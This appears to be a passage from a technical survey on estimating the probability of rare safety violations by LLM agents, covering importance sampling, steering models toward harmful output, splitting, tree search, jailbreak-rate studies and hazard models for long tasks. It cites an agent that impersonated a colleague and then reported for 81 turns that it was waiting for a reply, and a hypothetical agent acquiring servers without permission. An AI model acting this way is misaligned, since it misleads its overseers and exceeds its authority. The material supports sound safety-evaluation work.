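Suppose an agent leaks a confidential file in one run out of 1,000, and the changed agent does so in half of its runs. Each leak by the changed agent has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 500 of its 1,000 runs contain a leak, the estimate of the original agent's leak probability is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001. The relative standard error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need about a million runs to get the same error.

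The method can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the original agent leaks the file by email in 0.05% of runs and by upload in another 0.05%. The changed agent emails the file in half of its runs but uploads it in only one run out of a million. In 1,000 runs, there is a 99.9% chance that no upload occurs, in which case the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true value. If an upload does occur, its weight of 500 raises the estimate to about 50%. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but it looks stable at the wrong value because nearly every repetition gives about 0.05%.

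Yang, Mittal and colleagues separate the two sources of error. If $a$ is the share of the changed agent's runs that are unsafe, the squared relative standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-a}{a}+\frac{d}{a}\right],$$

where $d$ measures how unevenly the change amplifies different kinds of unsafe run. It is zero if every unsafe run becomes more probable by the same factor. In the upload example, $d$ is about 125,000, and the true standard error is nearly 16 times the probability itself. The evaluator can't reliably estimate $d$ from the sample, because the runs that make it large are the ones missing from the sample.

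### Making a model less safe on purpose

Angell and colleagues build the changed model by activation steering. They average the model's internal values separately over harmful and harmless examples, then add the difference while the model writes. To keep the weights even, they can mix the changed token probabilities with the original ones, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens so that the remaining tokens don't affect the weight.

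Most estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request agreed with those from 10,000 plain responses. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The comparison is rough at that level, since such an event appears only once on average in the 10,000 reference responses. The tests covered harmful, sycophantic and invented text, but not tool use.

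Steering requires examples of the bad behavior, which may not exist if the behavior is very rare. Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang, Mittal and colleagues, uses a substitute goal instead. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the substitute could be the delete command alone, which the event requires. The method trains a copy of the model to make the substitute more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original token probabilities. The penalty grows if the importance weights become too uneven. The evaluator then freezes the copy and estimates the event's probability from fresh samples.

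That agent is only an illustration. The experiments estimated the probability that particular words would appear in up to 50 tokens of text from GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, or that a simple classifier would label the text profane. For 60 single-word events on GPT-2 with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 95% of estimates from 128 samples after training typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

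For single-word events this rare, the method used a median of 5,670 times less compute than plain sampling, including training, to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. It also outperformed versions that could change only the model's internal values or only its final token scores. The savings were much smaller for events that required three words. For the rarest event with three words in any order, which had a probability of 3.7 in a million, the method used 11 times less compute. For all the three-word events with probabilities above 5 in 100,000, training used more compute than the method saved. A violation that depends on several of an agent's actions may be more like these three-word events than the single-word ones.

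*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such modified model. It repeatedly rewrites the end of a text, accepts or rejects each rewrite in a way that favors unusual texts, and then corrects for the bias. The paper uses this method to study how often a small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. In the comparison by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, the method found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of iterative unalignment.

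All weighting methods become less reliable as runs get longer, because the weight is a product over tokens. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio $P/Q$ varies independently at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 50 tokens, a typical weight is then off by a factor of 1.4. Over 5,000 tokens, which an agent can write in a single run, the factor is 34. A test on 50 tokens is therefore weak evidence that the same change would work for a whole agent run. Changing the agent only at one or two decisive steps would help, if the evaluator knows which steps those are.

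### Adding up probabilities along ordinary runs

If the unsafe act is one recognizable choice, an evaluator may not need a changed model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate their reference values with a simpler method. In each ordinary run, they add up the probabilities the model assigns to the target token at each step, stopping when the token first appears. On average, these sums equal the probability that the token ever appears.

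For the email agent, every step in state D would add 0.05 to the run's total. A run spends 2.22 steps there on average, which gives the correct 11.1%. If the chance of a leak were five in a billion per step, every run that reached D would still contribute to the estimate, whereas a count of leaks would almost always be zero. The method is much less useful if runs rarely reach D, or if the agent can leak in too many ways for the evaluator to add up their probabilities.

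### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the budget on partial runs that have already moved toward a violation. Suppose an agent reads confidential data in 2% of runs, and then leaks it with probability 0.5%. The overall probability is 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator can estimate it in two stages:

1. Start 1,000 runs, each with weight 1/1,000. On average, 20 of them reach confidential data. Save the complete state of each of these runs at that moment.
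2. Continue each saved run 50 times with fresh random draws. This gives 1,000 continuations, each with weight 1/50,000. On average, five of them leak.

The estimate is the total weight of the leaks, 5/50,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. If all the saved states are equally risky, the estimate's relative standard error is about 50%. Plain sampling would need about 40,000 runs for the same precision, and 2,000 plain runs would have an 82% chance of containing no leaks.

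Saved states usually aren't equally risky. Suppose only one in ten can lead to a leak, for example because the next email in the mailbox comes from an attacker, and the chance of a leak from those states is 5%. The overall probability is the same, but there is now a 12% chance that none of 20 saved states can lead to a leak. The standard error rises to 83%. Extra continuations can reduce it only to about 71%, so the evaluator has to start more runs to reduce it further.

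Each continuation starts from a complete saved state, including the whole context, so badly chosen stages don't bias the estimate the way badly chosen summary states in a learned Markov chain do.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to text while the model is writing it:

1. Start $N$ replies, each with weight $1/N$, and extend all of them by a few tokens.
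2. Group the partial replies that seem to have similar chances of ending in the rare event.
3. Give each group roughly the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's replies in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
4. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that contain the event.

Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but its precision depends heavily on which grouping is used. Early in a reply, Liu and colleagues group replies by the model's internal values, because the first few words rarely reveal how a reply will end. Later they group them by the score that defines the event, such as toxicity.

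One test estimated how often a 33-million-parameter model would continue a children's story with toxic text. Plain sampling of about a million replies found 13 toxic ones, which gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 with an uncertainty of about 28%. One version of the weighted ensemble, run 40 times with 14,336 samples each, gave an average of 1.25 in 100,000. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000, so the average has a standard error of about 26%. Because both rates are so uncertain, their agreement to within 1% is mostly luck.

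The better versions in this test were estimated to need about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling.

Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreak requests on Llama-3.1-8B, again with text only, using 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. The weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference than those of two methods that sample from a changed distribution, including the one by Angell and colleagues. But two of the three events they report in most detail had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain sampling would have given about the same spread or a smaller one for these. For the third event, at 0.25%, the weighted ensemble's spread was less than half that of plain sampling.

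The weighted ensemble's advantage is clearest when the definition of the event changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more replies counted, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Without new samples, the weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the new reference by 1% to 14%. The estimates from the two changed-distribution methods were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated their samples on the original event. For agents, this would matter whenever a company tightens its policy after an evaluation.

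### Splitting on a model's internal values

Parulekar and Liu (2026) study Wu and Hilton's question again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method, GA-AMLS, works on a model's internal values just before the model chooses a token. It sets a series of thresholds on how close the target token is to being the top choice, and multiplies the estimated chances of passing from each threshold to the next. At each threshold, it copies the points that pass and moves the copies slightly so that they aren't all identical.

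Tests of GA-AMLS used models with one, two and four layers, for 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton's two methods of searching over inputs often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Their other method, which recombines parts of the model's internal values, tended to overestimate the probabilities. GA-AMLS had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

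Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as heavily as one ten times too high. With $\alpha=2$, it is penalized nearly five times as heavily. GA-AMLS beat the recombination method on two of the three models at $\alpha=1.5$ and tied on the other, but lost at $\alpha=2$. Underestimates are usually more dangerous in safety work, so $\alpha=2$ is probably the more relevant setting. A method that happens to overestimate still can't replace a confidence limit.

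GA-AMLS also relies on a fitted distribution of internal values, and a poor fit caused some severe underestimates that more sampling wouldn't correct. It hasn't been tested on complete replies or on agents with tools.

### SCARCE and the choice of reference

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses learned scores to define the stages. In its language-model test, one model tries to jailbreak another in a conversation of up to 20 turns, without tools. A score based on the judge model's internal values measures how close each reply is to a jailbreak. SCARCE estimates how often the score passes a threshold, then uses labeled examples to correct for false alarms and missed jailbreaks.

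The average error was 2.6%, compared with 56.6% for a score that had worked well on images. However, the reference probabilities had an average margin of error of 27.9%, so the result shows only rough agreement, not 2.6% accuracy. On a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until Wang, Dong and colleagues recalibrated the method with labeled examples of that attack.

The event is also rare only because the study assumed that few users are attackers. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and the study multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as one in 1,000 users. An evaluator could measure a success rate that high by counting successful attacks and then do the same multiplication.

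Under SCARCE's assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate is ever more than 20 times too high. This guarantee holds even if the evaluator stops early. A limit on how far the estimate can be too low would be more useful for safety.

### Searching the likely branches

BOA, the program that Lin and colleagues built for their proposed search, explores one tree of possible text within each turn and another tree across turns:

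1. Within a turn, BOA extends the agent's response in chunks of four tokens, with up to ten alternatives at each point. It explores widely at first, then favors the branches that a judge model rates as more dangerous.
2. When a response contains a valid tool call, BOA runs the tool and starts a new chunk tree from the result. It explores the branches at one turn before moving to the next.
3. A finished run gets the judge's score. An unfinished branch gets the average score of five trial continuations of 100 tokens each. Scores then pass back up the trees, weighted by the probability of each branch.

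BOA also discards branches that are too improbable. A fixed cutoff wouldn't work, because every long run has a tiny probability. The likelihood budget $\varepsilon$ therefore sets a cutoff relative to runs of the same length:

$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon\,L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens in runs that the agent itself produces. If $T$ is the set of runs above the cutoff, the safety score is

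$$S=\frac{\sum_{\sigma\in T,\ \text{safe}}P(\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma\in T}P(\sigma)}.$$

Lin and colleagues also used BOA to test multi-step agents with tools, running four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench. They chose the prompts partly by whether the models' greedy runs had been safe, unsafe or mixed, so the mean scores don't estimate safety on the whole benchmark. (The selection they describe, six prompts in each of eight categories, would give 48 prompts, not 72.) The highest mean scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 70B. On prompts where all four greedy runs had been safe, Llama-3.1 70B's mean score was 0.88, so BOA found some unsafe behavior that didn't appear in the greedy runs.

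The search was cheap, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt:

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

Llama-3.1 8B used so many tokens because it often made invalid tool calls and tried again. BOA counts invalid calls as safe, which may have raised that model's score. At the other extreme, 1,100 tokens equals about eleven of the 100-token continuations, far too few to cover an agent's likely runs.

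BOA can also compare defenses. On seven prompt-injection cases, an instruction not to trust outside text raised Llama-3.1 8B's mean score from 0.396 to 0.825. A more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.327, though with so few cases the drop may be due to chance.

### Why a perfect score can hide a large risk

The safety score covers only the runs above the cutoff. Suppose an agent gives the same fixed refusal in 90% of runs and carries out a harmful request in the other 10%, using one of a million equally likely wordings. Each harmful run then has a probability of 1 in 10 million. If all the runs have the same length, $L_n$ is about 0.81. Even with a budget of one in a million, the cutoff is about 8 in 10 million, so the search discards every harmful run and the safety score is 1. Yet 50 ordinary samples would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one harmful run.

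The example is extreme, but language models can express the same action in many ways. Differences in a file name, a greeting or the order of two harmless steps can divide one unsafe behavior into a huge number of separate runs. Together, these runs can account for most of the probability even though each is very unlikely.

A search can still give a valid bound if it tracks the unexplored probability, as Wadhwa and colleagues' program does for single replies. If the runs in $T$ have total probability $m$, the true probability of an unsafe run lies between $m(1-S)$ and $m(1-S)+(1-m)$. In the example, this range is 0 to 10%. BOA's score is normalized to exclude the unexplored probability, so it gives no such range.

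BOA's reported scores are also harder to interpret than the formula suggests. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. If this fraction isn't weighted by probability, it depends on which runs BOA explored, and BOA is designed to find unsafe runs. Lin and colleagues also treat each tool result as certain once the agent has made the call. If a web search returns a malicious page one time in a hundred, BOA will either miss that page or treat it as if it always appeared.

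The experiments don't show whether search works better than repeated sampling, because they compared it with one greedy run per prompt. BOA is more convincing as a way to find failures than as a way to measure how often they occur. A search can reach a specific unsafe run that random sampling would take a million attempts to produce, and an engineer can then replay it and fix the cause. The evaluator still needs sampling, or a bound that includes the unexplored runs, to measure how often the agent fails.

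### What tool use adds

Each method makes different demands on the model and the environment:

| Method | Token probabilities | Saved copies of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Not needed | Not needed |
| Importance sampling | Needed for both models | Not needed |
| Splitting | Not needed | Needed |
| Search with probability weights | Needed | Needed |

A program can copy a partial text by copying its tokens, but to copy a partial agent run it must also restore the files, databases, permissions and running processes. Each continuation needs its own copy of these, because otherwise one continuation could delete a record that another is about to read. Each also needs a different random seed, since 50 continuations with the same seed might all be the same run. This is feasible in a simulated office or a virtual machine, but an evaluator can't reset a real customer or an outside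 website to an earlier state, and would have to simulate them instead.

Splitting has one advantage with agents, which is that their logs often show clear progress toward a violation, such as reading confidential data or gaining a permission. An evaluator can use these events as stages, whereas Liu and colleagues had to look for early signs in a model's internal values. A monitor automaton that already tracks the rule could supply the stages automatically.

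Importance sampling avoids copying but deliberately makes the agent more dangerous, so the evaluator must keep it away from real accounts and data. The evaluator could change the agent's behavior with a different prompt, but calculating the weights requires token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not expose.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that aims to work without access to a model's internals. It estimates a small probability as the product of larger probabilities over a series of increasingly severe events. For a closed agent, an evaluator could split runs between steps by saving the environment and sending the stored context back to the model. This works only if the stored context contains everything the model would have used in the original run, including any reasoning the provider hides.

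## How risk grows with longer tasks and repeated runs

An agent in daily use handles thousands of tasks, and some last for hours. To estimate the risk of using the agent for a month from a measured violation rate, an evaluator has to combine probabilities across steps and runs. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on how much the tasks differ and on whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

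### Hazard and survival

The hazard $\lambda_t$ is the probability that a violation happens at step $t$, given that none has happened before it. The survival probability $S_h$ is the probability that a run gets through $h$ steps without a violation. A run has to get past every step in turn, so

$$S_h = \prod_{t=1}^{h}(1-\lambda_t), \qquad P(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps}) = 1 - S_h.$$

This holds for any agent, because the hazard can be different at each step. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the chance of surviving $h$ steps is $(1-\lambda)^h$, which falls quickly as $h$ grows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps.

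The hazard of even a simple agent is rarely constant. For the email agent, the table of moves gives these values:

| Step | Runs still going before it | Hazard | Leak rate among runs still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 77% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

An agent in state D has a 5% chance of leaking at every step. Across all runs, the hazard starts at zero because the agent hasn't yet read anything confidential, peaks at 1.5% at step 4, and then falls as more runs end safely. Among the runs still going, the leak rate keeps rising toward 5%, because a run that has lasted longer is more likely to be in D.

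Only the hazard column belongs in the formula. An evaluator who used the last column instead would calculate a 22% chance of a leak within ten steps, instead of the true 9.5%, and a 100% chance with no step limit, instead of 11.1%. This mistake is easy to make with standard survival-analysis software because the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, treats anyone who leaves a study as still at risk. That makes sense for a patient who moves away but not for an agent that has finished its task. The lack of a safe ending in SafetyDrift's chain had the same effect.

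### One task repeated or many different tasks

For $n$ independent runs that each have probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each run independently has probability $p$ of reaching an unsafe state, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs does so is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. At 0.1% per run, the risk is about 1% over ten runs and 63% over 1,000.

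Now suppose that one task in ten fails 1% of the time and the others never fail. The average is still 0.1% per run. If a user picks one task at random and repeats it, the risk levels off at 10%, because nine times out of ten the user has picked a task that never fails:

| Runs | New random task each time | One random task repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
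| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10.0% |

In general, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ repeats of a random task is

$$1-\sum_t w(t)\,(1-p(t))^n,$$

which is one minus the safety version of pass^k. For a given average rate, variation between tasks can only lower this number.

Repeating the same task doesn't lower the expected number of violations, which is one per 1,000 runs in both columns. Nine in ten users who repeat one task see no violations, and the rest see about ten each. But if a company supplies the agent to 50 customers, and each repeats their own randomly chosen task 1,000 times, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one customer has a violation.

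Variation between tasks also makes the risk appear to fall over time. The user initially has a 10% chance of having picked a risky task. After 100 clean runs, that chance is down to 3.9%, so the risk of a violation in the next run has dropped from 0.1% to 0.039%. After 300 clean runs, the risk in the next run is about 0.005%. A graph of risk against the number of runs would show a steep decline, although no task has become safer. Researchers have faced the same problem when studying whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

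### The half-life of an agent

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measured how often agents completed each of 170 tasks in software, security and reasoning, and compared this with the time each task takes a human. The data measure task failure, which is different from a safety violation because an agent can fail a task harmlessly or complete it after breaking a rule. But the same questions would apply to a graph of violations against task length.

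Success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life $T_{50}$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord suggests this is because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

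The constant-hazard model fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model fits human data less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

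In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. The new evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data:

$$S(t)=\exp\!\left[-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right].$$

The scale $s$ sets the overall level of risk. The hazard is constant if $\kappa=1$, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa<1$, and rises if $\kappa>1$. The fitted $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

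The choice of $\kappa$ matters most far from the half-life. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks:

| | Constant hazard | $\kappa = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. High success rates are the important range for safety, since a 1% failure rate is already high for a serious violation.

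### Why success curves cannot settle the question

A curve of this kind can fall because the hazard falls within each task or because the tasks differ in difficulty, as in the example of the repeated random task. Ord raised the second possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that no success curve of either standard form can rule out differences in difficulty, however precisely it is measured.

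METR's log-logistic curve is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. If $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly this curve. More generally, let $k$ be the Weibull shape within a single task. In Zhao's model, where tasks differ by a random difficulty factor, every $k$ from $\beta$ upward can produce the curve. With $\beta=0.8$, tasks with a falling hazard ($k=0.8$), a constant one ($k=1$) and a rising one ($k=2$) all give the same graph. The same argument applies to the Weibull fits, so a fitted $\kappa$ of 0.6 shows only that $k$ is at least 0.6.

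In the log-logistic case, $\beta$ is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its curve is therefore compatible with a constant or rising hazard and gives little support for a falling one.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task supply the missing information. In Zhao's model, a task with difficulty $Z$ and length $t$ has success probability $\exp[-Z(t/s)^k]$. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this:

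$$\exp\!\left[-2Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right]=\exp\!\left[-Z\left(\frac{2^{1/k}\,t}{s}\right)^{k}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This remains true after averaging over difficulties, so an evaluator can find $k$ by comparing the two success curves.

With a constant hazard, two 30-minute runs carry the same risk as one 60-minute run. If the hazard rises within a task, the second half hour of a long run is riskier than a new 30-minute run. Two 30-minute runs then carry the same risk as a single run of less than an hour, such as 42 minutes when $k=2$. If the hazard falls, they carry the same risk as a single run of more than an hour.

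Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. No model's 95% interval for $1/k$ was entirely above 1, which means that the repeated runs give no clear evidence of a falling hazard. Several intervals for the stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, were entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard:

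| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on a task | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with baseline human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate from different batches was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). Succeeding twice on a task was therefore about as likely as succeeding once on a task 1.2 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the factor would be 2.

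These results depend on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent. If a shared fault makes runs succeed or fail together, the hazard appears to rise when it doesn't. Comparing runs from different batches removes faults within a batch, but not those that affect all batches.
- The mix of difficulties is the same for short tasks and long ones.
- The success curve really has the log-logistic form.
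- A task that takes a human 30 minutes behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer task.

METR's data can't test the last assumption, because each task has only one length. If it is false, the result may mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for humans. The last row of the table also shows that the evidence for a rising hazard disappears in the newer release when the analysis uses only tasks with baseline human times.

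Given the proof, evaluators cannot safely infer a falling hazard from success curves, and the evidence for a rising hazard is at best suggestive. Running the same task at several lengths, many times each, would test this directly. Until someone does, evaluators have no good basis for assuming that an agent becomes safer or more dangerous the longer it works.

### Measuring the hazard step by step

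Logs usually record the step at which a safety violation happened, so an evaluator can calculate the hazard at each step directly instead of inferring it from tasks of different lengths.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used an artificial task modeled on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment about delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or take one marshmallow and end the run. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received two. Eight models completed 84,540 runs under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself first.

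The agent took the early reward in 17.6% of runs. In about a third of those runs, it did so at the first step, where the hazard was 6.2%. Over the remaining 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7%. If it had stayed at 6.2% for all 20 steps, the agent would have been expected to take the reward in 72% of runs.

This sharp fall comes partly from mixing very different runs. For example, the odds of taking the reward at any step were 8.65 times as high with a child persona as with an adult persona. For individual models, the hazard was nearly flat in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku and spiked early in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It peaked twice in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, with one of the peaks late in the run.

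Unless the late peak is due to chance, the hazard must rise at some point for at least some of those agents, because if each agent's hazard were constant, the hazard across the group could only fall. A monitor that covers only the first few steps would miss these late failures.

The task is very different from a test of agent safety, because the rules allowed an agent to take the marshmallow at any time. Each agent could also see the step number, and some may have responded to that rather than to the length of the conversation. The experiment is more useful for showing that models with similar totals can fail at quite different times.

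### When one error leads to another

A hazard can rise because an agent builds on its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

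They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, to find where such errors begin. In the larger of the two collections, the first harmful error typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of all the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error, and a typical response changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

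The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. Runs in which an agent noticed an early mistake and fixed it would mostly have succeeded and been left out. A language model did all the annotation, and no one checked its agreement with human annotators. In 92 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so these too are task failures rather than safety violations.

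Wang, Wen and colleagues review experiments that provide better evidence that errors lead to more errors. In one, researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier output, and its later accuracy fell. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite observational figures, such as GPT-4's success rate at editing code, which was 90.5% overall and 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may arise because failed edits are more common in difficult files, where the next edit is also more likely to fail.

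A small Markov chain shows how much recovery could matter. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3%. A contaminated run fails with probability 5% and recovers with probability $r$. These numbers are illustrative, not measured:

| Chance of recovery per step | Runs that haven't failed after 100 steps | Long-run hazard per step |
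|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 31% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 64% | 0.5% |

In all three cases the hazard starts at zero and rises, because a run has to become contaminated before it can fail. Raising the recovery rate from 0% to 25% cuts the long-run hazard by a factor of about six, even though errors occur just as often.

For a safety property, an agent's recovery from an error helps only if it happens before the violation. It is therefore useful for evaluators to measure how often an agent corrects a dangerous belief in time, which requires examining successful runs as well as failed ones.

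### Predicting when the first unsafe output will come

An evaluator can estimate the number of attempts before the first violation instead of the probability of a violation. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the first one comes after 1,000 attempts on average. But there is a 10% chance that it comes within the first 106, so the average is a poor guide to how long a user can rely on the model.

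Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, developed a method that predicts a safe number of attempts for each prompt. The target is a lower bound $\hat L(X)$ on the time $T$ of the first unsafe response to prompt $X$, such that

$$\Pr\bigl(T \ge \hat L(X)\bigr) \ge 0.9.$$

It works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a first set of prompts, and train a model to predict from a prompt how soon an unsafe response will appear.
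2. For a second set of prompts, decide in advance how many responses to sample for each. To save money, sample none for some prompts, chosen at random with known probabilities.
3. Estimate how often an unsafe response arrives earlier than predicted. Give extra weight to prompts that had a low chance of selection.
4. Make the predictions more cautious until the estimated share of early arrivals is at most 10%.

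The guarantee holds, within a margin that allows for chance variation in the second set, even if the trained model predicts badly. The responses to a prompt don't have to be independent, so an attacker may adapt each attempt to the previous one. But the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts in later use.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B to the beginnings of sentences. A classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every sampling budget. A simpler way of allocating the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

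The 90% is an average over prompts, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of prompt. In the earlier example, nine in ten tasks never fail. A bound of one million runs for every task would satisfy the guarantee, because the safe tasks alone provide 90% coverage. Yet a user with the tenth kind of task would have a violation after about 100 runs. For the same reason, an evaluator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% coverage holds for that group.

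The method could apply to agents if each attempt were a complete run, but the experiments didn't involve tools. The toxicity test used 500 responses for each training prompt, and 500 runs of a complex agent task could cost thousands of dollars.

### Repeated attempts at a task with milestones

Some harms require several successes. An agent that sets up its own servers without permission, for example, might first need to obtain an account, then money, then computing power. It reaches the unsafe state only after completing a chain of $k$ milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the probability of getting there in $B$ attempts depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

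Suppose that each milestone has the same small success probability $p$, and that each attempt at one milestone counts toward $B$. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs $k$ successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at any of $B-k+1$ attempts and has probability $p^k$ each time, so the risk is at most

$$(B-k+1)\,p^k \approx Bp^k.$$

If the agent keeps its progress, any $k$ successes among the $B$ attempts are enough. There are $\binom{B}{k}$ ways to place them, and the risk is about

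$$\binom{B}{k}p^k \approx \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

With four milestones, $p=0.1\%$ and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a risk of about 1 in 10 billion and the second about 4 in a million. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16. If checkpoints save progress at only some milestones, the risk falls in between.

The figures of 169 and 10 attempts follow from the formulas when applied to forty clean tests, ten at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, forty failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 8.8% at each milestone, since $(1-0.088)^{40}$ is about 0.025. If every failure erases all progress, the risk is at most $(B-3)\times 0.088^4$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted bound extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk passes 1% at the 11th attempt.

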